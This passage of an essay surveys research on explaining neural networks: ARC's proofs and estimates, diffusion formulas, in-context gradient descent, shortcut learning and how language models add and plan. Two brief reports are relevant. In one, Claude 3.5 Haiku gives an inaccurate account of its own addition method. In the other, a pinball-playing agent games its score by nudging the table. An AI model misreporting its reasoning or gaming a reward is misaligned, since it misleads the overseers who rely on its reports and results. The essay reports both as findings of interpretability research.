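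Shorter proofs generally required more understanding. For example, the researchers could not shorten the part about copying, and they think this is partly because they don't know how the weights do it. More faithful explanations also seemed to give better guarantees. Some of the short proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number, and these gave the best guarantees on the networks where that was closest to true. The trend was moderate, explaining 41% of the variation in the clearest case.

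*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations for both accuracy and simplicity, and a test based on such proofs showed gaps in the explanations of group-operation networks. But the shortest proofs here give poor guarantees even though the explanation is basically right. Gross and colleagues mainly blame small errors with no pattern to them. These errors mostly cancel out in reality, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the same direction, so the possible error grows with every step. When the researchers approximated each weight matrix separately, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why the errors cancel.

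ARC helped fund this work and concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Its mechanistic estimates instead assume that small errors are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) applied this approach to the same kind of network, and the estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

### Random networks are easier

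The assumption that errors are unrelated works best when the weights are random. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a way to predict the average output of an untrained network without running it. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of stacked layers.) The method starts by treating the activations in each layer as following a bell curve, then tracks the most important departures from it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

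Such a network has more than 300,000 weights, so ARC can make efficient predictions about a random network hundreds of times larger than the trained one it failed to explain. The tasks differ slightly, since one is to predict an average output and the other an accuracy, but the comparison suggests that the difficulty comes from what training puts into the weights. ARC says that specific departures from the bell curve can matter much more in a trained network, and that its method would need some kind of advice about which ones to follow.

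ARC then ran a contest to improve the method, again on random networks. The contestant jamesrahenry reports in *Predicting a network without running* that the formulas did less well in the first phase, where the networks were 32 layers deep. Sampling was still ahead among the methods that contestants had made public, and one team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula method would have come about fifth. LLM agents directed by humans ran most of the experiments in the later write-ups. The second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Formulas should do better on these networks, since jamesrahenry found that they beat sampling at that width even in much deeper networks.

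### Is the standard too strict?

ARC asks for more than most people mean by an explanation, because it also requires predicting how often the network makes mistakes. Without meeting that requirement, someone could still describe how the 432-parameter network finds the second-largest number and treat its errors as noise, as Nanda and colleagues did with much of what their explanation left out.

Sampling is also hard to beat on a network this small. Running 10,000 random sequences takes almost no time and gives the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A correct explanation could easily do worse than sampling just because it takes more computation to apply. Surprise accounting avoids this problem, but nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimisation went into a trained network. Even for a network with ten parameters, ARC could say only that 40 bits was plausible.

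The standard is also too lenient in one respect, because an estimate can be accurate without helping anyone understand the network. Two teams in the contest found that multiplying their formula's answer by about 0.992 made it three times better, and nobody can explain why. ARC tells contestants in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in finely tuned constants, but such constants would improve a method's score in a comparison of error against compute. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

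The best argument for a numerical standard is that it stops people from declaring success too early. The five neurons with neat formulas make a convincing story, and the hand-built network shows that the same idea can solve the task. If no estimate were required, researchers might stop there and overlook the other eleven neurons.

Failing ARC's test therefore doesn't settle whether people can follow a network's method. But the 432-parameter network also falls short of the ordinary standard, because nobody has set out all the steps by which it gets from ten numbers to an answer. That is a warning to anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely, and ARC thinks the field probably has to make networks of this size easy to explain first. It is weaker evidence for holism, because five of the neurons have roles that can each be described in a sentence, and a couple of readers made noticeable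 progress on the rest in their spare time.

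## Formulas that predict what trained networks do

While ARC starts from a network's weights, some theorists start from the training data and the network's general layout. They derive a formula for what training should produce and compare it with a real network. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) does this for a type of image generator, and its formula predicts the individual pictures the generator makes.

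### Why a perfect denoiser only copies

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program takes a real image, shrinks its pixel values and mixes in random noise:

noisy image = a · original + σ · noise, with a² + σ² = 1

As a falls from 1 to 0, the image turns into pure noise. The network learns to estimate the original from the noisy version. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the network's estimate at each step. In the version Kamb and Ganguli studied, the starting noise completely determines the picture.

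The best possible estimate has a simple formula. Any training image could be the original, but some are more likely than others, so the best guess is a weighted average:

estimate = Σ wᵢ · (training image i), with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖noisy image − a · image i‖² / 2σ²)

The double bars stand for distance, so training images that resemble the noisy image get more weight. As the noisy image moves towards one training image, that training image's weight rises and pulls it closer still, until the result is an exact copy. A network that did its training task perfectly would therefore never make anything new. Real diffusion models make new images, so they must fall short of the task in some useful way.

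### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli worked out how this happens in convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across an image. The output at each pixel depends only on nearby pixels (locality), and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears (translation symmetry).

They then derived the best estimate that a network with these two restrictions could make. The formula is almost the same, but it now estimates each pixel separately. It compares the patch around the pixel with every patch of that size in the training images, and averages the central pixels of those patches. With symmetry alone, the formula could produce only shifted copies of training images. With locality alone, it could combine patches from different images, but only in their original positions. With both, it produces mosaics of patches from any position in any training image.

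Suppose the training set has just two images, one all black (−1) and one all white (+1), and the patches are 3 × 3. The weight given to white at each pixel depends only on the sum of the nine noisy values in the patch around it. When a² and σ² are both 0.5 and the sum is 1, white gets about 94% of the weight. A perfect denoiser would sum the whole image, so the weight would be the same at every pixel. With 3 × 3 patches, the weights at distant pixels come from separate sums and can differ. In a finished picture, each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. Two training images can therefore produce an enormous number of new pictures, including stripes two pixels wide, though not stripes one pixel wide.

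*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to images made of tokens and shows why small patches help. With two colours there are 2^64 possible 8 × 8 images but only 512 possible 3 × 3 patches, so a training set can cover a much larger share of the possible patches than of the possible images.

### How closely the formula matched

The formula needs a patch size at each step of the process, and Kamb and Ganguli chose the size at which the formula best matched the trained network. The patches start large and shrink to 3 × 3 by the end, and no theory yet predicts their sizes. This is a small weakness, because a single number per step gives little freedom to match the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour picture.

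They then gave the formula and each network the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures, using 100 pairs per network. The table shows the median r², which is 1 for a perfect match. The figures in brackets are for the perfect denoiser, which only copies. ResNet and U-Net are two common layouts for convolutional networks.

| Training images | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 (0.61) | 0.89 (0.70) |
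| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.94 (0.68) | 0.93 (0.80) |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.95 (0.42) | 0.90 (0.41) |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 (0.47) | 0.85 (0.55) |

The formula fits the U-Net trained on faces worst, and a version without translation symmetry raises that network's score to 0.90. This makes sense because the U-Net can use the whole image to determine each pixel's position, which is useful when eyes and mouths usually appear in the same places. The ResNet can use at most 17 × 17 pixels at once. The scores in the table come from networks that removed the noise in 150 steps. With 20 steps, the score for the U-Net trained on faces drops from 0.85 to 0.75, and this drop remains unexplained.

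The formula also accounts for a well-known fault of image generators. Networks trained on clothing sometimes produce trousers with three legs, and the formula produces the same trousers from the same noise. In the late steps, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture becomes a leg or not regardless of how many legs there already are. This is a good explanation by the standard of predicting new cases, because the formula predicts which pictures will have the fault.

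### Where the formula falls short

Many diffusion models also have attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture exchange information and so break the assumption of locality. For a U-Net with attention trained on CIFAR-10, the formula scored 0.77, against 0.48 for the perfect denoiser. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to form a recognisable object from the formula's mosaic, often by smoothing the background, and the formula can't explain how it does this.

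Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, ran a harder test against a network called NCSN++. On CIFAR-10, Kamb and Ganguli's formula scored 0.66. The best patch formula scored 0.76, but only after they had tuned it to imitate another trained network and added that network's pictures to the formula's training set. This is still far below the 0.93 that the other network scored by itself.

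The Wiener filter, a much older method, scored 0.72. It is the best denoiser that uses only weighted sums, and it is calculated from just the average of the training images and how pairs of pixels vary together. A score of around 0.7 is therefore weak evidence for patch mosaics in particular. Kamb and Ganguli did not compare their formula with a Wiener filter, so we don't know how close a simpler formula would have come to their 0.95.

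Researchers also disagree about where locality comes from. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, Lukoianov and colleagues found that the training images can produce it even when the network's layout doesn't require it. When they made invisible edits to those images, the trained network became sensitive to different pixels. Because they changed the data directly, this is strong evidence that the data matter. But *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) describes networks with different layouts that learned from the same 1,000 faces and produced different kinds of pictures, so the data can't be the only factor. In other experiments, networks with different layouts turned the same noise into nearly identical pictures. The small set of faces may explain why the results differ.

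Even where the formula matches the network's output well, it describes only what the network computes, not how, so it is an explanation at what Marr called the computational level. Using the formula requires searching the whole training set for every pixel. The network can't simply store the patches and look them up, because CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contain about 150 million pixel values, while the main layers of the ResNet have only about 3.5 million weights. It must approximate the same result by some less demanding method.

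It still counts against the view that nothing short can be said about what such a network does. Like the description of DECtalk, the account is a short rule plus a very long table, here the training set.

### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

For some very simple transformers, a formula can predict the weights themselves. Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) studied a simple version of in-context learning in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Each prompt has its own hidden rule, y = w · x, where x is a list of ten numbers. The network sees ten examples of x and y and has to predict y for a new x.

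An ordinary program could solve this by gradient descent. If it starts with w at zero and takes one step of size η to reduce the squared error on N examples, it gets

w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

and its prediction for the new input is

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_new)

An attention head does something similar. It scores how well each earlier token matches the current one, and adds up information from the earlier tokens in proportion to those scores. Standard heads first convert the scores into percentages with a function called softmax. Without that conversion, which makes the attention linear, the head's output is

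Σ valueᵢ (keyᵢ · query)

The head's weights can be set so that the values are yᵢ, the keys are xᵢ and the query is x_new. The two sums then differ only by the factor η/N, which the weights can also supply. A single layer can therefore perform a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt without changing its own weights.

For example, suppose the rule is y = 2x, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and η = 0.4. The head computes (0.4/2) × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct. If both examples were (1, 2), it would compute only 2.4, because one step doesn't always reach the correct answer.

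This proves that a layer could work this way, but not that training would produce such a layer. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained one, and its weights matched the predicted ones after a simple rescaling. Averaging the trained and predicted weights left the loss unchanged. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. This is better evidence of the network's method than the diffusion results are, because it compares the network's weights with the theory. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention can't do better than one step of gradient descent on this kind of task, which gives a reason why training arrives at this solution.

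The claim needs correcting for deeper networks. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which adjusts the inputs before each step:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x

Here X is the table of example inputs and I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The adjustment shrinks the directions in which the examples vary most, so the next step makes more even progress. To match a five-layer network, the researchers had to fit η and γ separately for each layer, and simple rescaling no longer aligned the weights. Ahn and colleagues (2023) also describe what transformers learn as preconditioned gradient descent, which takes steps of different sizes in different directions.

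The match was also worse with softmax, the standard kind of attention. When x and y arrived in separate tokens, a two-layer network appeared to use its first layer to combine each pair and its second to take one gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. A prompt with three examples of translated sentences isn't a linear regression problem, and these experiments provide little evidence about how a language model handles it.

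### Predicting word vectors from word counts

The program word2vec gives each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, by training on which words appear near each other. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) credits Levy and Goldberg with connecting these lists to a table of pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI = ln(P(both words together) / (P(first word) · P(second word)))

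If two words each fill one position in 1,000, they would occur together by chance once in a million. If they actually occur together 20 times in a million, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 20, or about 3. Roughly speaking, training adjusts a short list of numbers for each word so that multiplying two words' lists together gives their PMI.

*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada et al., 2025) gives explicit formulas for how word2vec-like models change during training. It builds on earlier work on linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function such as ReLU between them. Training these networks is still complicated because the weights in different layers multiply one another.

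*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) solves this problem by splitting the statistics of the training data into separate patterns, each with a strength s. If the starting weights are small and suitably arranged and the inputs are uncorrelated, each pattern develops independently of the others. The amount a that the network has learned of a pattern then follows

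da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The value of a rises slowly at first, then faster, and levels off at s. If a starts at 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 is half learned at time 1.3 and a pattern of strength 1 at time 3.5. The network therefore learns the strongest patterns first. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* shows that a simple model with a reweighted loss learns all the patterns at the same time, so the order depends on the training setup.

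If this kind of theory is right about word2vec, word counts determine what the embeddings contain, and someone could calculate it without training anything. That includes their linear structure, such as the step from "man" to "woman" being similar to the step from "king" to "queen". *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) connects the shapes that appear inside models to symmetries in the text, much as the symmetry of modular addition leads to waves.

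However, word2vec only looks up two lists of numbers and multiplies them, so a theory of its embeddings can explain why a language model might represent words in a certain way, but not what the model then does with those representations.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. (This is Jamie Simon, not the Simon of the two watchmakers.) Kamb and Karkada are among the 14 authors. They give five lines of evidence:

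- Theorists can solve some simplified cases exactly, including linear networks.
- Networks become easier to analyse as their size approaches infinity. Depending on the scale of the starting weights, an infinitely wide network either learns new internal representations or barely changes the ones it started with.
- Simple laws describe some overall quantities. For example, the loss on new data falls as a power law when the network, the training set or the amount of computation grows.
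- Theorists can separate the effects of the settings that engineers choose. One result lets engineers tune the learning rate, which is the size of the training steps, on a small network and reuse it on a much larger one.
- Different networks often turn out alike, as when different image generators make nearly the same picture from the same noise.

One of the laws concerns sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. When gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step, with learning rate η, the sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and stays there. The limit can be derived from a bowl with curvature λ, where each step multiplies the displacement from the lowest point by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 15 gives −0.5, so the distance shrinks, while a curvature of 25 gives −1.5, so it grows. The distance stops shrinking when the curvature reaches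 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

This law holds for several kinds of network, but it does not describe what any of them has learned. Simon and colleagues accept this limitation. They mainly want to predict coarse averages, and they think tracking individual weights in a large system is nearly hopeless.

Predicting averages is different from explaining how a particular trained network works. Two networks can have the same loss and sharpness but use different methods. Wolfram had already allowed for laws about the loss, so they don't count against his view. The diffusion formula is better evidence against it because it predicts individual pictures, and the regression result is better still because it predicts weights.

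Simon and colleagues mostly leave the study of how particular networks work to mechanistic interpretability. They compare that field to biology and learning mechanics to physics. They doubt that researchers can work out what a network's parts mean from mathematics alone, since nobody can write down a formula for distinguishing cats from dogs. But they hope mathematics can show when interpretability researchers' assumptions hold, such as the assumption that features are directions in activation space.

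They also answer the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory, arguing that deep learning's success is recent, that experiments are now quick and cheap, and that most sciences took decades to develop. This reply is reasonable, but its claims would be equally true if the theory never arrived. They respond to the objection that language models are too complicated by conceding that a theory of them will take a long time and pointing out that partial theories are already useful. Learning-rate transfer is a good example, although it helps engineers train a model without explaining what the model does.

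Some critics say we need a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues think we need both, and the cases above support them. Kamb and Ganguli's formula contains the entire training set, and the theory of embeddings starts from a table of word counts. Neither explains why photographs or sentences have the statistics they do.

A last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues think breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI working alone. They add that some human oversight will be necessary unless people trust AI systems to police themselves. They think a theory people can understand would help with that oversight.

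## Capable systems that turned out to use simple methods

Nobody can write down a formula for distinguishing cats from dogs, but researchers have examined systems that do tasks like this one, and several times they found a plainer method than the performance suggested. However, people use "simple method" for three different things:

- A short algorithm is one procedure that handles every input, like counting the inputs that are on and subtracting two if both are.
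- A large collection of simple rules has no central procedure. Each rule is easy to state, but there may be thousands of them.
- A shortcut relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data, and it fails wherever that stops being true.

The explanation of a network is short if the network uses a short algorithm, but may need to be long if it uses thousands of rules. Finding that a system uses a shortcut mostly shows that it isn't doing the job people thought it was.

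### Votes from small patches

Before deep networks took over, the best programs for recognising photographs counted small visual features and ignored where in the picture they were. To such a program, five wheels and no frame would be better evidence of a bicycle than a bicycle. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a neural network with the same restriction, called BagNet. It scores each small patch of a photograph separately for every category, and then takes an average:

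score(category) = average of that category's scores over all patches

They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Older programs that count features | up to 75% |
| BagNet with patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 80.5% |
| BagNet with patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 87.6% |
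| VGG-16, a standard deep network | 90.1% |

The photographs were 224 pixels wide, so even the larger patches covered only about 2% of the picture. Because BagNet scored each patch independently, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches had led to its answer. Fingers against a greenish background were one of the best signs of a tench, a large fish, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. BagNet recognised book jackets by their lettering, so it misclassified a miniskirt with letters on it as one.

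BagNet's design forces it to work this way, so its accuracy shows that voting is enough to do well on ImageNet, but not that ordinary networks vote. Brendel and Bethge therefore tested ordinary networks. If a network adds up independent votes, blanking out several patches together should lower its score by the sum of the drops from blanking out each one alone. This was roughly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart. VGG-16 also still classified 79.4% of images correctly after an algorithm scrambled their shapes but kept their local textures. Deeper and more accurate networks fitted the voting account less well.

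Patch voting is therefore a decent description of VGG-16 and a worse one of its successors. Many later image networks also have attention layers, so the result may not apply to them. Brendel and Bethge explain how the votes from the patches combine, but not how the deep network that produces each vote recognises fingers. (The mosaic formula for image generators has a similar gap.) In my three-way division, BagNet uses a large collection of rules, some of which, like the one about fingers, are shortcuts.

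### A tag in the corner

Researchers often call a shortcut a Clever Hans strategy. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioner's facial expressions. Hans stopped answering when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

The best-known case in machine learning also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. They divided each classifier's output into shares, one for each pixel of the input image. For one classifier, the largest shares in many horse pictures went to pixels in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Removing the tag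 greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse". Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse".

That classifier used Fisher vectors, an older statistical summary of local image features, rather than a neural network. The deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely affected it.

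The deep network had its own shortcut, though. Its input had to be square, so the researchers' software padded the edges of pictures that weren't. Aeroplane pictures usually have plain blue sky at the edges, and the network had learned to use the resulting padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its answers. The researchers missed this when they looked through the network's heatmaps by hand, and noticed it only after a program had sorted the heatmaps into groups.

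Finding a shortcut like this explains only part of what a system does. The network used several strategies to recognise aeroplanes, and even the horse classifier sometimes used the horse and rider, or the wooden hurdles around them. Whether a strategy counts as a shortcut also depends on where people plan to use the system. Another network that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied played a pinball video game without using the flippers. It nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. This works very well in the video game, but a real pinball machine would end the game after a few hard shoves.

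### Three accounts of addition

Addition is a good test for language models because people know several methods for it and researchers can check every answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates that the answer is about 92. Another uses only the last digits, and has in effect memorised that adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

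The researchers then suppressed the features for the final 6, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92, so the explanation is not exact. When asked how it had got 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is the method schools teach rather than the one the researchers had traced.

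In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in four language models using questions such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to answer correctly. One was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range more likely. Others responded, for example, to even numbers or to numbers in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a rule of this kind.

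A few such rules can together pick out an answer that none could alone. Suppose one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts answers from 140 to 165, and a third boosts answers ending in 8. Only 158, the right answer to 226 − 68, fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they argue that it is neither a proper algorithm nor plain memorisation.

Their ablations support the account. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on questions where the rule applied, and by less on other questions. In one model, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their rules fitted the question, brought accuracy close to zero. The rules also appeared gradually during training. They did not replace an earlier method, whereas the trigonometric method did in the small networks that learned modular addition.

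Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came to what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that each model represents a number by its position on four circles and a straight line. They call this shape a helix. A number a has the coordinates

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

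To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle, as in the clock method for modular addition. The positions for 36 and 59 are:

| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| T = 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| T = 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| T = 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching on GPT-J, copying in the fitted helix instead of the real activation. This restored about 86% as much of the right answer's score as copying the real activation did. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions restored about 73%. The helix did worse than that summary on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the model probably also represents numbers in ways the helix leaves out.

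### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears when we consider how a neuron would use one of these circles. Suppose a neuron receives the wave cos(2π(s − 5)/10), where s is the sum. The wave equals 1 when s ends in 5, and 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6. With a bias of −0.9 and a ReLU, the neuron outputs zero unless s ends in 5. A researcher who examined only this neuron would find a rule about last digits, while one who examined the activations it reads would find a circle, and both would be right. The circle with T = 10 likewise fits Claude's last-digit path, and the straight line and the largest circle fit its rough-size path.

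It is still unclear whether the rules are all pieces of one procedure. Nikankin and colleagues think the waves are only part of a more complicated mechanism. Some of the features in Claude support their view, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, which doesn't correspond to any of the circles. The step that combines the two numbers' angles could settle the question, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate it. They showed which layers turn the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, but not how the layers do it.

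A later paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found something closer to a single procedure in Llama-3.1-8B. To work out which month comes six months after August, for example, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does the addition with the same circles it uses for ordinary sums, whose periods include 2, 5 and 10. The model also arranges the months in a circle, but it doesn't use that circle for the addition. Finding a neat shape in a network's activations therefore doesn't show that the network uses it for a particular calculation.

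*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an addition module in a single layer of a model. Some neurons handle the circle of 2, others the circle of 5, and so on, and each behaves much the same whether the question is about numbers, days or months. When the researchers changed the positions on the circles, the model named a different month. But they had to make the signal many times stronger than it naturally gets, and Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

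So for small sums in this model, the evidence now favours a fairly short algorithm carried out by neurons that look like separate rules. That may not hold for larger numbers, where the model has to carry digits. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers, the column sums and the carries become readable from its activations at around the same layers. *Close enough?* (2026) describes related work in which the carry is a noisy continuous quantity. A value just below 1 can drift above it, making the next digit wrong by one. A model using only unrelated rules would not obviously make errors in that pattern.

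Training also affects which method a network learns. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) shows that a small model trained on multiplication with suitably formatted digits represents the carry explicitly. It argues that this doesn't contradict the findings about heuristics, because nothing in the large models' training data forced them to carry systematically.

### Rules for a board game

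In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Networks trained on lists of moves from Othello games, without being shown a board, usually predict a legal next move. A 2024 analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that one such network relies on many separate rules, though some had taken the networks' success as a sign that they track the whole board.

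Many rules can still together form an exact method. In Othello, one such rule is "this square is empty, the next two squares to the right hold the opponent's discs, and the one after that holds mine, so this square is legal". There are 960 rules of this form, one for each possible combination of playable square, direction and length of line, and together they cover every legal move. They all follow one pattern, so a single sentence can explain them. The network must first compute from the moves which player holds each square, and its rules are probably less regular. A list of a thousand rules is only the start of an explanation, and the next step is to check whether they share a pattern, as the neurons for addition partly do.

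Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, further trained Othello networks to reconstruct the board from the moves. The reconstructed boards often had mistakes, but even then the legal moves were frequently the same as on the real board. The networks seemed to have kept the board information their original task needed and discarded much of the rest.

### Orbits without Newton

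The same team trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an r² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They trained the network further to predict forces, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. Given the true masses, positions and velocities, a comparison model led the program to the correct law.

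Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had separate rules for particular tasks. Their results are strong evidence that what the network had learned wasn't organised around Newton's law, because if it had been, further training should have brought the law out easily. The results are weaker evidence about how the network originally predicted orbits, because further training changes the weights, and Vafa and colleagues deliberately studied how the network learns new tasks, not its internal steps.

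An accurate predictor doesn't need Newton anyway. Johannes Kepler showed that planets move in ellipses before Newton explained why, and a program that fits an ellipse to past positions can extend the curve. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the length of the input can decide between the two methods. Newton's approach needs only the last two positions, because for a short time step Δt

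next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) · Δt²

and gravity sets the acceleration. An ellipse takes more points to pin down. Liu and colleagues used probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a quantity from a network's activations:

| Positions the network could use | r² for the force | r² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
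| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks with long inputs also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Kepler's method is therefore a short algorithm when the network predicts an orbit around a single sun. It would become a shortcut if someone used the network on a rocket firing its engine, because the rocket's path isn't an ellipse.

We can't conclude that the original network used ellipses. Liu and colleagues changed the set-up in several ways, most importantly by giving positions as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and their network never formed an accurate map of which tokens were near each other, so it would have had trouble computing a distance, let alone a force. Liu and colleagues also used only probes and didn't intervene on the networks, so even their networks may not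 use these quantities.

### Networks that plan

Some networks turned out to do more than researchers expected. Language models produce one word at a time, so a model could write a rhyming couplet by improvising until the last word and then choosing one that rhymes. Anthropic's researchers expected to find this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's next line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

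Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead. Inserting features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 other poems made the model end its line with the inserted word 70% of the time, often changing the whole line to suit it. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tool may have missed some of the features.

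In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The network learned from rewards alone, without being programmed to look ahead. The researchers found plans in its activations, and changing a plan changed what the network did. Its planning method strongly resembles a search that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at the same time. The network began to benefit from extra computing time at the same point in training as the plans appeared.

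These cases are evidence against the view that capable networks only ever use tricks, but they don't support holism. A search is itself a short algorithm, and in both cases researchers found a part with a clear role and changed the network's behaviour by changing that part.

### The methods that analysts can find

All these findings come from a biased sample, since a simple method is much easier to recognise than a complicated one. Kantamneni and Tegmark focused on GPT-J, which got 80.5% of the sums right, rather than Llama3.1-8B, which got 98%, because GPT-J's neurons are easier to interpret. The evidence for the clock method was also weaker in Llama. Nikankin and colleagues found their circuits using questions the models had answered correctly, and defined the types of rule by looking for patterns a person could identify. Neurons that fitted none of the types had no clear pattern.

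Researchers also tend to find what they already know how to look for. Goodfire says it wouldn't have found the addition module without earlier work on circles, and Liu and colleagues note that a probe works only if someone has guessed the right quantity in advance. This bias has limits, since the rhyme study contradicted the researchers' guess. Inspection by hand missed the padding shortcut even though it was simple, so a behaviour that nobody has explained may have a simple method too.

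This doesn't weaken the individual findings, but it means researchers can't use the published successes to estimate how much of a large model's behaviour has a simple explanation. To make that estimate, they would need to choose the behaviours before looking inside the model and publish every failure, as the Alignment Research Center did with its 432-parameter network.

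## Whether the neurons of large networks can be read one by one

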